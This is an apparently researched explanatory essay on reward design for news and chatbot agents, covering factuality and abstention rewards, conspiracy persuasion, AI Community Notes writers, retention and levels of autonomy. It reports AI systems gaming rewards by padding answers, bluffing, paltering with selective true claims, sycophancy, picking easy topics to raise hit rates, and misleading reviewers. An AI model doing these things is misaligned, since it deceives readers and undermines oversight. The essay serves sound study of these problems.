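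The original checking program took two minutes per answer, so the team ran many of its steps in parallel and cut this to less than five seconds. They then compared several versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
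| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision, but also the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. The model had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term mostly prevented this padding, but it returned when the weight on detail increased.

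Rewarding precision alone reduced the total number of claims from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer, but the number of supported claims rose. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it means the precision term also rewards some detail: a single correct claim earns only 0.5, while ten earn 0.91 and 50 earn 0.98. Chen and colleagues set the weight on detail to zero in the model they present as their main result. Its gains therefore come from rewarding precision and relevance, though in the abstract they credit a reward with all three terms.

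The relevance term reintroduces a kind of approval, from a language model, but it can add at most 0.1 to the reward, so it can't make up for a larger loss in the other terms. A newspaper could similarly cap how much clicks add to a post's reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a preference score to its factuality reward, along with a format score and a penalty for excessive length.

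About a third of the main model's claims still lacked support after training, though some may be true claims for which the search found no evidence. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results. They used different models for training and evaluation, but both versions of the program follow the same procedure and may make the same mistakes.

An error count can also fall when a model says less. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke the company's rules, and rewarded them for correct verdicts. The models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors fell too, but mostly because the models made fewer statements. The explanations were no better grounded in the rules.

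### When should an agent say that it doesn't know?

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages bluffing.

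Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

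A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at 67% confidence. A 2026 version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also argues that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

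The proposal concerns tests, but the same scoring rule works as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with a threshold of 50%. They compared this with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

Both versions used a form of RL that samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer in a group is either wrong or an admission of ignorance, the two-valued reward gives them all −1, and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward scores the admissions higher, so they become more likely. If the group also contains right answers, the average rises and admissions can become less likely, so the model does not simply learn to refuse.

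The table gives averages over four sets of questions for a Llama model that could consult retrieved documents. The last column is the remainder after right and wrong answers:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model gave right answers 7.8 percentage points less often with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued one, but it gave less than half as many wrong ones. When it answered, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% under the two-valued reward. Without retrieved documents, the two-valued reward raised wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-valued one cut them to 20.5%. These results support the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that such errors are not inevitable, because models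 can decline to answer.

Rewarding engagement as well would weaken this protection. Suppose that any definite answer earns a bonus of e points over "I don't know", because users like definite answers whether or not they are right. Adding e to the expected score changes the condition for answering to:

p > t − e(1 − t)

With a threshold of 75% and a bonus of 1 point, the newspaper's chatbot does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. With a bonus of 3 points, which equals the penalty for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile if there is any chance of being right. (These bonuses are illustrative.) The newspaper could restore the original threshold by giving the same bonus for an honest "I don't know", or by removing the bonus altogether.

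### What an instruction to be accurate can achieve

A developer can tell a model to be accurate instead of changing the reward. The best evidence that this can work comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

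The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third, with 818 participants, the instructions told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate model with access to web searches rated the claims, and the table shows the share it judged clearly false when GPT-4o argued for a theory:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
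|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

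Participants in the first experiment rated the conspiracy-promoting chatbot as more informative and collaborative than the debunking chatbot, and its arguments as stronger. Training on such ratings could therefore favour the chatbot that misleads people. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, but debunking received higher overall ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments. The paper does not reconcile this with its other results.

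The experiment is weaker evidence about what a trained accuracy reward would do. Costello and colleagues recruited participants separately for each experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the model with or without the accuracy instruction. More importantly, the model had not been trained to get round the instruction. El and Zou also told their models to stay faithful to the facts, yet Qwen's social media posts contained more unsupported figures after it was trained on an audience's choices. An instruction stays the same while training changes the model, whereas a reward for accuracy can oppose the pressure for engagement at every update, provided the checker can detect the falsehoods.

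The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build such resistance into a model. It tested four newer models, which were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief, by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. OpenAI evidently did something different, but the experiment can't show whether a factuality reward was responsible.

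### What true but selective claims leave unsolved

The model could still mislead people under the accuracy instruction. When GPT-4o did argue for a conspiracy theory under the instruction, its effect on belief was 64% of the standard version's. Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 5 points, although the checker rated 91% of the theories across the experiments as false. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false.

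A claim-by-claim reward would have the same difficulty with "Utility tests find lead above the legal limit in residents' tap water". The program would extract true claims, find support for each one in the utility's report and give the post 100%. In the imperfect-checker example, this is the kind of post that grew from 0.4% to 7.6%. GPT-4o misleads people to some extent even when it is only instructed to persuade them with true claims. A model trained on both clicks and claim-by-claim accuracy would also be rewarded for finding the selection of facts that gets the most clicks, so the remaining effect in the experiment may understate the problem.

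Rewarding detail does not solve this, because every fact counts equally, whether or not the reader needs it. A post would earn as much reward for giving the date of the tests as for saying that only three homes in 200 were affected. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, and a newspaper could use a similar list to penalise omissions. An editor could require any post about the lead tests to say how many homes were affected and where they were. This could work for a story the editor has read closely, but someone has to know in advance which omissions would mislead readers.

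## What can stand in for trustworthiness when facts cannot be checked?

Many misleading posts mislead through emphasis or concern events so recent that nobody has evidence yet, so a program that checks claims one at a time can't detect them. Developers can instead reward an agent for signs that usually accompany trustworthy content, such as a reputable source, approval from people who normally disagree, a considered judgement, or an audience that keeps coming back. Each of these is also a proxy, so an agent may be able to score well on it without becoming more trustworthy.

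### Ratings of the source

A source rating is a score that experts or members of the public give a publisher, and it applies to every article that publisher puts out. A platform can add the rating to a post's ranking score or demote publishers that fall below a threshold, as Facebook did with low-scoring publishers around the 2020 US election. The rating exists before the article does, so it works even on breaking news.

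A politically balanced crowd can judge the trustworthiness of news sources well. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, which included mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds. When the researchers gave both parties' ratings equal weight, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, cite later studies that also found close agreement between crowds and experts.

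The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who had never heard of the outlet they were rating. So part of its success came from distrust of unfamiliar outlets, which would also count against a good new one.

Source ratings would not restrain the newspaper's post-writing agent. All its posts link to the same newspaper, so they would all receive the same bonus, which cancels out of the exponential formula. The misleading post about the lead tests would keep its full advantage in clicks.

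Ratings can influence an agent that chooses its own sources. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI system that wrote corrections to posts on X and compared its links with those in corrections people wrote. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI system's sources averaged 3.48 and people's averaged 3.21. But the ratings, from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, covered only 58% of the AI system's links and 38% of people's. Social media sites were the largest unrated group.

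A reward based on source ratings could push an agent away from an official's own post even when it is the best evidence. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published. An agent could also game a source rating by citing a respected outlet's article for a claim it doesn't support, or for a true fact that misleads out of context.

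### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X attaches short corrections called Community Notes to some posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X does not decide by majority vote, which would let the larger political group approve any note that suited it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the equation that its software uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

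predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant μ reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater term iᵤ reflects how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are positions on a line, which the software infers from past ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's status depends on the note term iₙ, which measures the helpfulness that viewpoints and generosity can't explain. In the original version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), X shows a note if this term is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or lower.

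Suppose that four people rate four notes on the post "Lead in EVERY home the utility tested". Three of the raters lean left (fᵤ = −1) and one leans right (fᵤ = +1). They are equally generous, so we can set their rater terms to zero. Half of the 16 ratings are "helpful", so μ is 0.5. (The ratings are illustrative.)

| Note | Three left-leaning raters | Right-leaning rater | Rated helpful by | Note viewpoint fₙ | Note term iₙ | Result |
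|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 75% | −0.5 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 25% | +0.5 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.5 | Not helpful |

For note B, the equation predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right-leaning one. Viewpoint completely explains the ratings, so the note term is zero. Note B therefore scores no higher than note C, although three times as many people found B helpful. The real software estimates all the terms together and pulls a note's term towards zero when the note has few ratings, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of appearing.

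Unlike a claim-by-claim check, raters can reward a note for supplying what a post left out, such as the 197 homes where the utility found no lead above the limit. But the equation corrects only for viewpoint, not for ignorance that both sides share. If all four raters believed a false statement in note A, its note term would still be 0.5.

The notes that pass have a good record on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. A 2024 study cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found 97% of notes on that subject entirely accurate. The paper also cites research in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note.

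The system is much weaker at correcting falsehoods that one side wants to believe. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rating company NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on only 13. The absence of a note is therefore poor evidence that a contested post is true.

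Organised groups can also block notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted while leaving other notes almost unaffected. The share needed depended on how polarised the other raters were.

### AI agents that write for cross-group approval

On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI note writer to the programme. These systems research a post, write a note and submit it to the same human raters who judge notes written by people. They closely resemble the newspaper's agent, but they are rewarded when people who usually disagree approve of their notes.

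X enforces this reward through a quota. A writer's *hit rate* is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% lets a writer publish about 20 times as many successful notes, which gives developers a strong reason to optimise for ratings.

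X's own system, the Community Writer, optimises for them at several stages:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the system drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model each draft up to three notes. X trained one of the two on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful.
3. A scoring model picks the best draft from each version. It predicts whether raters will think that the note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion.
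4. Further models reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed. One of them compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources, to check that the evidence matches.
5. After publication, the system watches the ratings and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

Li and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2025. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft and combine the predictions into an expected note term, which would be the reward for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, warned that a model trained this way might write persuasive but inaccurate notes or adopt a bland, inoffensive style.

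AI writers have been very successful by the programme's own measure. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, reports that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. For notes on political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 the Community Writer alone was producing 52% of all the notes X showed.

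Li and Bakker's AI writer had a lower success rate than people who wrote notes on the same posts (13% against 18%), probably because AI writers could respond only after enough users had asked for a note, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all judged the AI notes more favourably on average than the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

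### Have the note writers learned to sound persuasive?

All of these results measure ratings, so AI notes could be scoring higher because they are more accurate or because they are better presented. The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study point partly to presentation. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and unbiased language. When they gave a note less than full marks, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%), but called them incorrect about as often (24% against 23%). This suggests that tone and sourcing account for much of the AI notes' advantage, although the AI notes may still have contained fewer errors, since they received fewer ratings below full marks.

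Training on ratings can't have produced that advantage, because Li and Bakker used a general-purpose model and improved their system by inspecting its mistakes. Current language models easily produce a neutral tone with plenty of links, and raters like it. If training strengthens that style, it will be less useful to raters for telling a well-researched note from a poor one.

De and colleagues provide some evidence that raters also respond to substance. They studied notes that an AI system drafts and then revises after suggestions from volunteers. Scores improved most when the system adopted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. Such changes should have made little difference if raters responded only to style.

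Raters have also stopped some obvious errors. In October 2025 an AI writer claimed that a days-old video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of the draft and a US senator repeated the claim, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The approval rule governs only what X displays, and volunteers have to see a draft before they can reject it, so a rejected draft can still spread.

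The 97% accuracy figure comes from notes written before anyone optimised a language model for these ratings, so it may not hold for AI notes. As an illustration, if 3% of notes were inaccurate and training gave convincing inaccurate notes an advantage of Δ/β = 1, their share would rise to about 8%. The ratings would not reveal this, but fact-checkers could detect it by checking a random sample of AI notes every few months.

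A milder distortion has already appeared in the choice of subject. The developer of the midterms bot found that raters liked its notes on harmless topics, such as the causes of body odour, but reacted badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. To get more successes, the bot began writing about health as well as elections. An agent can raise its hit rate by avoiding the falsehoods that most need correcting, even if none of its notes is misleading. The first stage of the Community Writer automates a similar choice. It keeps only 17% of the posts in the largest feed of candidates, partly because it drops posts that too few people will see.

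The risk is greater when a few bots write many of the notes. Indicator reports that eight AI bots were writing half of X's Community Notes by May 2026. A weakness in one popular model could therefore affect a large share of the corrections people see. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has also warned that someone could deliberately train an AI note writer to favour certain narratives while appearing neutral, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*.

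### Asking people what they think on reflection

Engagement measures what people do in the moment, which they may later regret. A platform can instead ask people what they want to see. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues built a third feed that ranked tweets by *stated preference*, meaning whether participants had said they wanted more tweets of that kind. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards political opponents than the engagement-based feed.

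The stated-preference feed also risked strengthening echo chambers, because people tend to ask for posts from their own side. A writer could score well by criticising nobody and telling readers they were right all along. People also can't judge a post by facts they don't know. A reader who has seen only that the utility found lead in residents' tap water may sincerely want more posts like it, because she thinks it has informed her.

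When people rate a chatbot after seeing the consequences of its advice, they have some of the knowledge they lacked during the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues, who built the simulated shop in which a chatbot invented product features, tested this in another 2025 paper, *RLHS*. A shopper who has just heard from a chatbot that a phone has 5G can only guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and the chatbot's claim influences that guess. In their method, evaluators first see a simulated outcome, such as the shopper discovering that the phone lacks 5G, and then rate the conversation. Because the outcomes are simulated, developers don't have to wait months for real ones.

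In simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings. A study with real people supported the result. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method can help even when the AI system's own model of the world generates the outcomes.

Hindsight works best when a bad answer usually leads to a visible bad result. In the earlier example, which uses illustrative numbers, a chatbot assures a reader that her untested water is safe. The honest answer earned 40% approval, and the assurance earned 90% from readers who didn't notice it was unfounded. If the utility later tests every street and finds lead on 5% of them, 95% of readers will see nothing wrong with the assurance. Its approval rate will be about 86%, more than twice that of the honest answer. For the honest answer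 to score higher, the newspaper would have to subtract more than nine thumbs-up for each reader whose water contained lead. Asking later gives raters more information, but somebody still has to decide how much a rare, serious harm should count.

### Does rewarding return visits change the goal?

Companies often present retention, meaning whether users come back, as a healthier target than clicks. Retention is hard to optimise directly because a return visit may happen weeks later, and nobody can tell which of the hundreds of items a person saw brought them back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save images, looked for earlier signs that users would return.

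The team took users who had been active on at most one day a week and trained a model to predict, from what they did on a particular day, which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65% to 70% of the time. The best predictors were saving Pins, exploring from one Pin to related ones, and engaging deeply with varied content. When the team compared people with their own usual behaviour, a higher than normal rate of clicks went with *less* activity later, so clicks can rise while retention falls.

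Pinterest turned these signs into a reward for each recommendation:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action in the session, such as saving or downloading a Pin, r₂ is the value of the action after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later actions less credit. If γ is 0.9 (an illustrative value), a save at the third step after the recommendation earns 81% of the credit for a save at the first.

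In live tests, this reward raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. An earlier Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), used return visits to saved Pins as its signal and also raised active users by about 0.1%. Such gains can be valuable to a large company, but they are too small to suggest that the recommendations changed much.

One of the new signals, a penalty for Pins that people opened and abandoned within a second, at first backfired for less active users. Average results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period these users became less engaged and less likely to return, which the average did not show. For them, a visit of more than half a second was already a sign of interest, so the penalty applied to Pins they liked. The problem disappeared when the team used a half-second limit for these users.

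Retention is a better measure than clicks in one way, because it can fall when readers leave after discovering that a post deceived them.

Otherwise, retention only lengthens the period over which a company measures engagement. Pinterest's version lengthens it only slightly, because the ranking software's reward consists mostly of actions within the same session. Wang and colleagues measured sessions, time spent and active users, but not whether the site's content was true, which matters less for pictures of kitchens than it would for news.

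OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows the limits of retention as a reward more clearly. Users were more likely to return each day to the sycophantic HH version, so a retention reward would have favoured it too. The newspaper would have the same problem with its post about lead in residents' tap water, because readers who are now afraid of it may come back every morning for news.

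## Does the harm come from the goal or from the autonomy?

The newspaper could make its click-trained agent safer by changing the reward or by letting the agent do less without supervision. Some argue that the reward matters more because an agent with the wrong goal will mislead people even under close supervision, and this claim has good support. They also argue that an agent with the right goal needs little supervision, but this claim is much weaker because nobody can write a complete reward and an agent may not learn the goal that its reward describes.

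### Levels of autonomy

In the broad sense, autonomy covers how many steps an agent takes without approval, which tools it has and how far ahead it plans. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the word more narrowly, for the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user. At the newspaper, where the user is an editor, the levels might look like this:

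| Level | Editor's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The editor writes the posts, and the agent suggests wording when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The editor and the agent share out the posts and can change each other's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes the posts, and asks the editor for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but the editor must approve each post before publication |
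| 5 | Observer | The agent publishes by itself, and the editor can only read its logs or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort agents by risk, and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for operating undersea machines remotely. The scales' labels are easy to confuse. On the scale described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI system, which helps only when a person asks, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the person, and the agent leads the work.

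Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, meaning how well it performs on tests, and from its agency, which depends on its tools. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Giving it many tools but making it ask before using them would increase its agency and reduce its autonomy. Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, so even a very capable model can work at level 1.

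Facebook's ranking software had low agency, because it could do little except put posts in order, but high autonomy, because nobody approved each user's feed. Such feeds therefore show that software can promote divisive content without many tools, but not whether human approval would have helped.

### Changing the reward while autonomy stays the same

A direct test of the claim would keep an agent's autonomy fixed and change its reward, as some of the experiments on approval and accuracy did. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less often when rewarded for correctness instead of approval. Wei and colleagues more than halved the share of wrong answers just by scoring admissions of ignorance above errors.

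Very low autonomy doesn't prevent the problem either. El and Zou's models wrote one message at a time and could not publish anything, yet text feedback from a simulated audience made Qwen's social media posts more likely to contain unsupported figures. A newspaper editor who used such a model at level 1 would get wording suggestions from the same policy, so she would see more bad ones, though she might reject them.

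In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) use *strategic deception* to describe a system that can produce true output when rewarded or instructed to do so, but produces deceptive output when deception is rewarded. Changing the reward should change such a system's behaviour, but a model may keep making random errors under any reward.

An equally direct test of autonomy would be to train several agents on the same reward and vary only how much each could do unsupervised. Feng and colleagues propose ways to measure autonomy but did not run this comparison.

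### When human approval fails

Approval protects people only if the approver can notice what is wrong. With a chatbot, the approver is often the person being misled. The user in the booking experiment saw a false confirmation but not the error message. Even the judges in Wen and colleagues' study, who earned a bonus for being right, accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on approval.

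The newspaper's editor is better placed because she can open the utility's report, but she may not do so for every post. Feng and colleagues warn that users at level 4 can lose interest and approve actions without much thought. They add that level 4 may be about as risky as level 5 if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something risky.

A second AI system could help the editor by pointing out errors, an approach known as scalable oversight. Ward and colleagues argue that this makes deception harder but doesn't remove the incentive for it. The agent still gets more reward if it misleads the editor, and now it also benefits from misleading the second system.

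Human control has worked well when people had a separate source of evidence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. If they could have consulted only the faulty computers, human control would have been much less useful.

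Training can also make a reviewer look more effective than she is. If the newspaper penalises the agent for the kinds of post she rejects, the agent will learn to write very few of them. She will have almost nothing to reject, but misleading posts she can't recognise will still get through, as they did with the imperfect software checker.

### How goal, review and volume combine

An illustrative calculation shows how a better goal compares with closer supervision. Training on clicks raised the share of misleading posts from 2% to 29% in the earlier example with the exponential formula. Suppose that a better reward keeps the share at 2%. The newspaper can run either agent at level 4, with 10 posts a day and an editor who stops 80% of the misleading ones, or at level 5, with 1,000 posts a day and no review. The number of misleading posts it publishes per day would be:

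| | 10 posts a day, reviewed | 1,000 posts a day, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Click reward, 29% misleading | 0.58 | 290 |
| Better reward, 2% misleading | 0.04 | 20 |

The better reward divides the number of misleading posts by 14.5, whether or not an editor reviews the agent's posts. Moving from the unreviewed agent to the reviewed one divides it by 500. An unreviewed agent with the better reward therefore publishes about 34 times as many misleading posts as a reviewed agent trained on clicks. If the total is what matters, these numbers contradict the claim that the goal matters more than the autonomy.

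However, most of the 500-fold difference comes from volume. Writing fewer posts divides the number of misleading posts by 100, while review divides it by only 5. If the editor could review all 1,000 posts equally well, she would reduce 290 misleading posts to 58, while the better reward would reduce them to 20. But checking 1,000 posts a day would take her 150 hours if each took nine minutes, as a short biography took professional fact-checkers. Cutting the volume to what she can manage would also remove nearly all the newspaper's accurate posts.

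The total is the right measure only if extra posts reach extra people. Suppose that each reader sees ten posts a day, however many the agent writes. Her exposure then depends on the share of published posts that are misleading:

| | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Click reward | 7.6% | 29% |
| Better reward | 0.4% | 2% |

By this measure, the better reward achieves more than the editor. The total matters more if the agent uses its extra capacity to find new readers, for example by writing a separate post for every neighbourhood. Jones and Bergen treat the speed and low cost of machine writing as a risk separate from its persuasiveness, because fast, cheap writing can increase how many arguments people see. They also cite psychological research suggesting that repeated exposure can make a claim more believable.

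### Why limit autonomy if the goal is the problem?

The calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to mislead people at every level of autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that more autonomy makes inaccuracy worse. Their scale of autonomy runs from a program that only prints a model's output, through agents that choose tools and decide when to stop, to an agent that writes and runs its own code beyond the limits its developers set. They call the last kind fully autonomous and argue that nobody should develop it.

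Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by collecting claims about the benefits and harms of agents from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news, then considering how each would change with autonomy. They find that inaccuracy and untruthfulness come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. More autonomy makes both worse, because an error by the model may lead it to choose the wrong tool, and later steps may build on the result. If each step has an independent 2% chance of introducing an error (an illustrative figure), a ten-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one. They also warn that an agent could tailor false content to people's current fears and post it on several platforms.

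This is a reasoned analysis, not an experiment, and it doesn't compare agents with different rewards, so it can't establish that autonomy matters more than the goal. It does show why an agent with a good reward may still need limits, since some mistakes are ones that nobody rewarded. Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. The newspaper can delete a post about contaminated water, but readers may already have shared screenshots and changed their minds about the tap water.

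Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a broader case against AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry mainly that people could lose control of systems more intelligent than humans, which would be far more serious than misleading posts. They argue that this danger requires intelligence, *affordances* (the range of actions a system can take) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others), and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control.

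Their argument against agents nevertheless depends heavily on bad goals. They name misspecified rewards as one of the two main ways that training by reward could produce a dangerous agent. They want to limit agency partly because they doubt that anyone can specify a goal completely. A full description of unacceptable behaviour might have to list an exponentially large number of cases. Someone who thinks goals matter most could accept all of this and still be more optimistic than they are about writing good goals.

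If rewards are always incomplete, limits on autonomy can protect readers from flaws that nobody has thought of. Suppose the newspaper is 90% sure that its new reward will keep the share of misleading posts at 2%, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw will raise it to 29%. At 1,000 unreviewed posts a day, it should expect an average of 47 misleading posts a day, 29 of them from the possible flaw. At ten reviewed posts a day, the expected number falls to about 0.09, but the newspaper gives up hundreds of accurate posts.

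### Could an AI system have no stake in the result?

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of statements without pursuing goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea and blame misaligned AI on "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. In their view, models plausibly acquire it by imitating people, and rewards for pleasing human evaluators then strengthen it.

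Their predictor would learn from a fixed set of data. The data would distinguish "a website claimed that the city's water is unsafe" from "the city's water is unsafe", so that the system wouldn't treat every claim as a fact. Training would reward the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happened after it gave an answer, which rules out clicks, thumbs-up and return visits as rewards. Although the proposal aims to remove agency, much of it therefore restricts what training may reward.

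The 2026 paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof relies on assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. The paper also specifies what a system for separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The guarantees don't cover misuse. A newspaper could ask an honest predictor which of five drafts would get the most clicks and always publish that one. The predictor's answers would be truthful, but the newspaper would again be selecting posts for clicks, with the same risk of misleading its readers.

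### How a correct reward can produce the wrong goal

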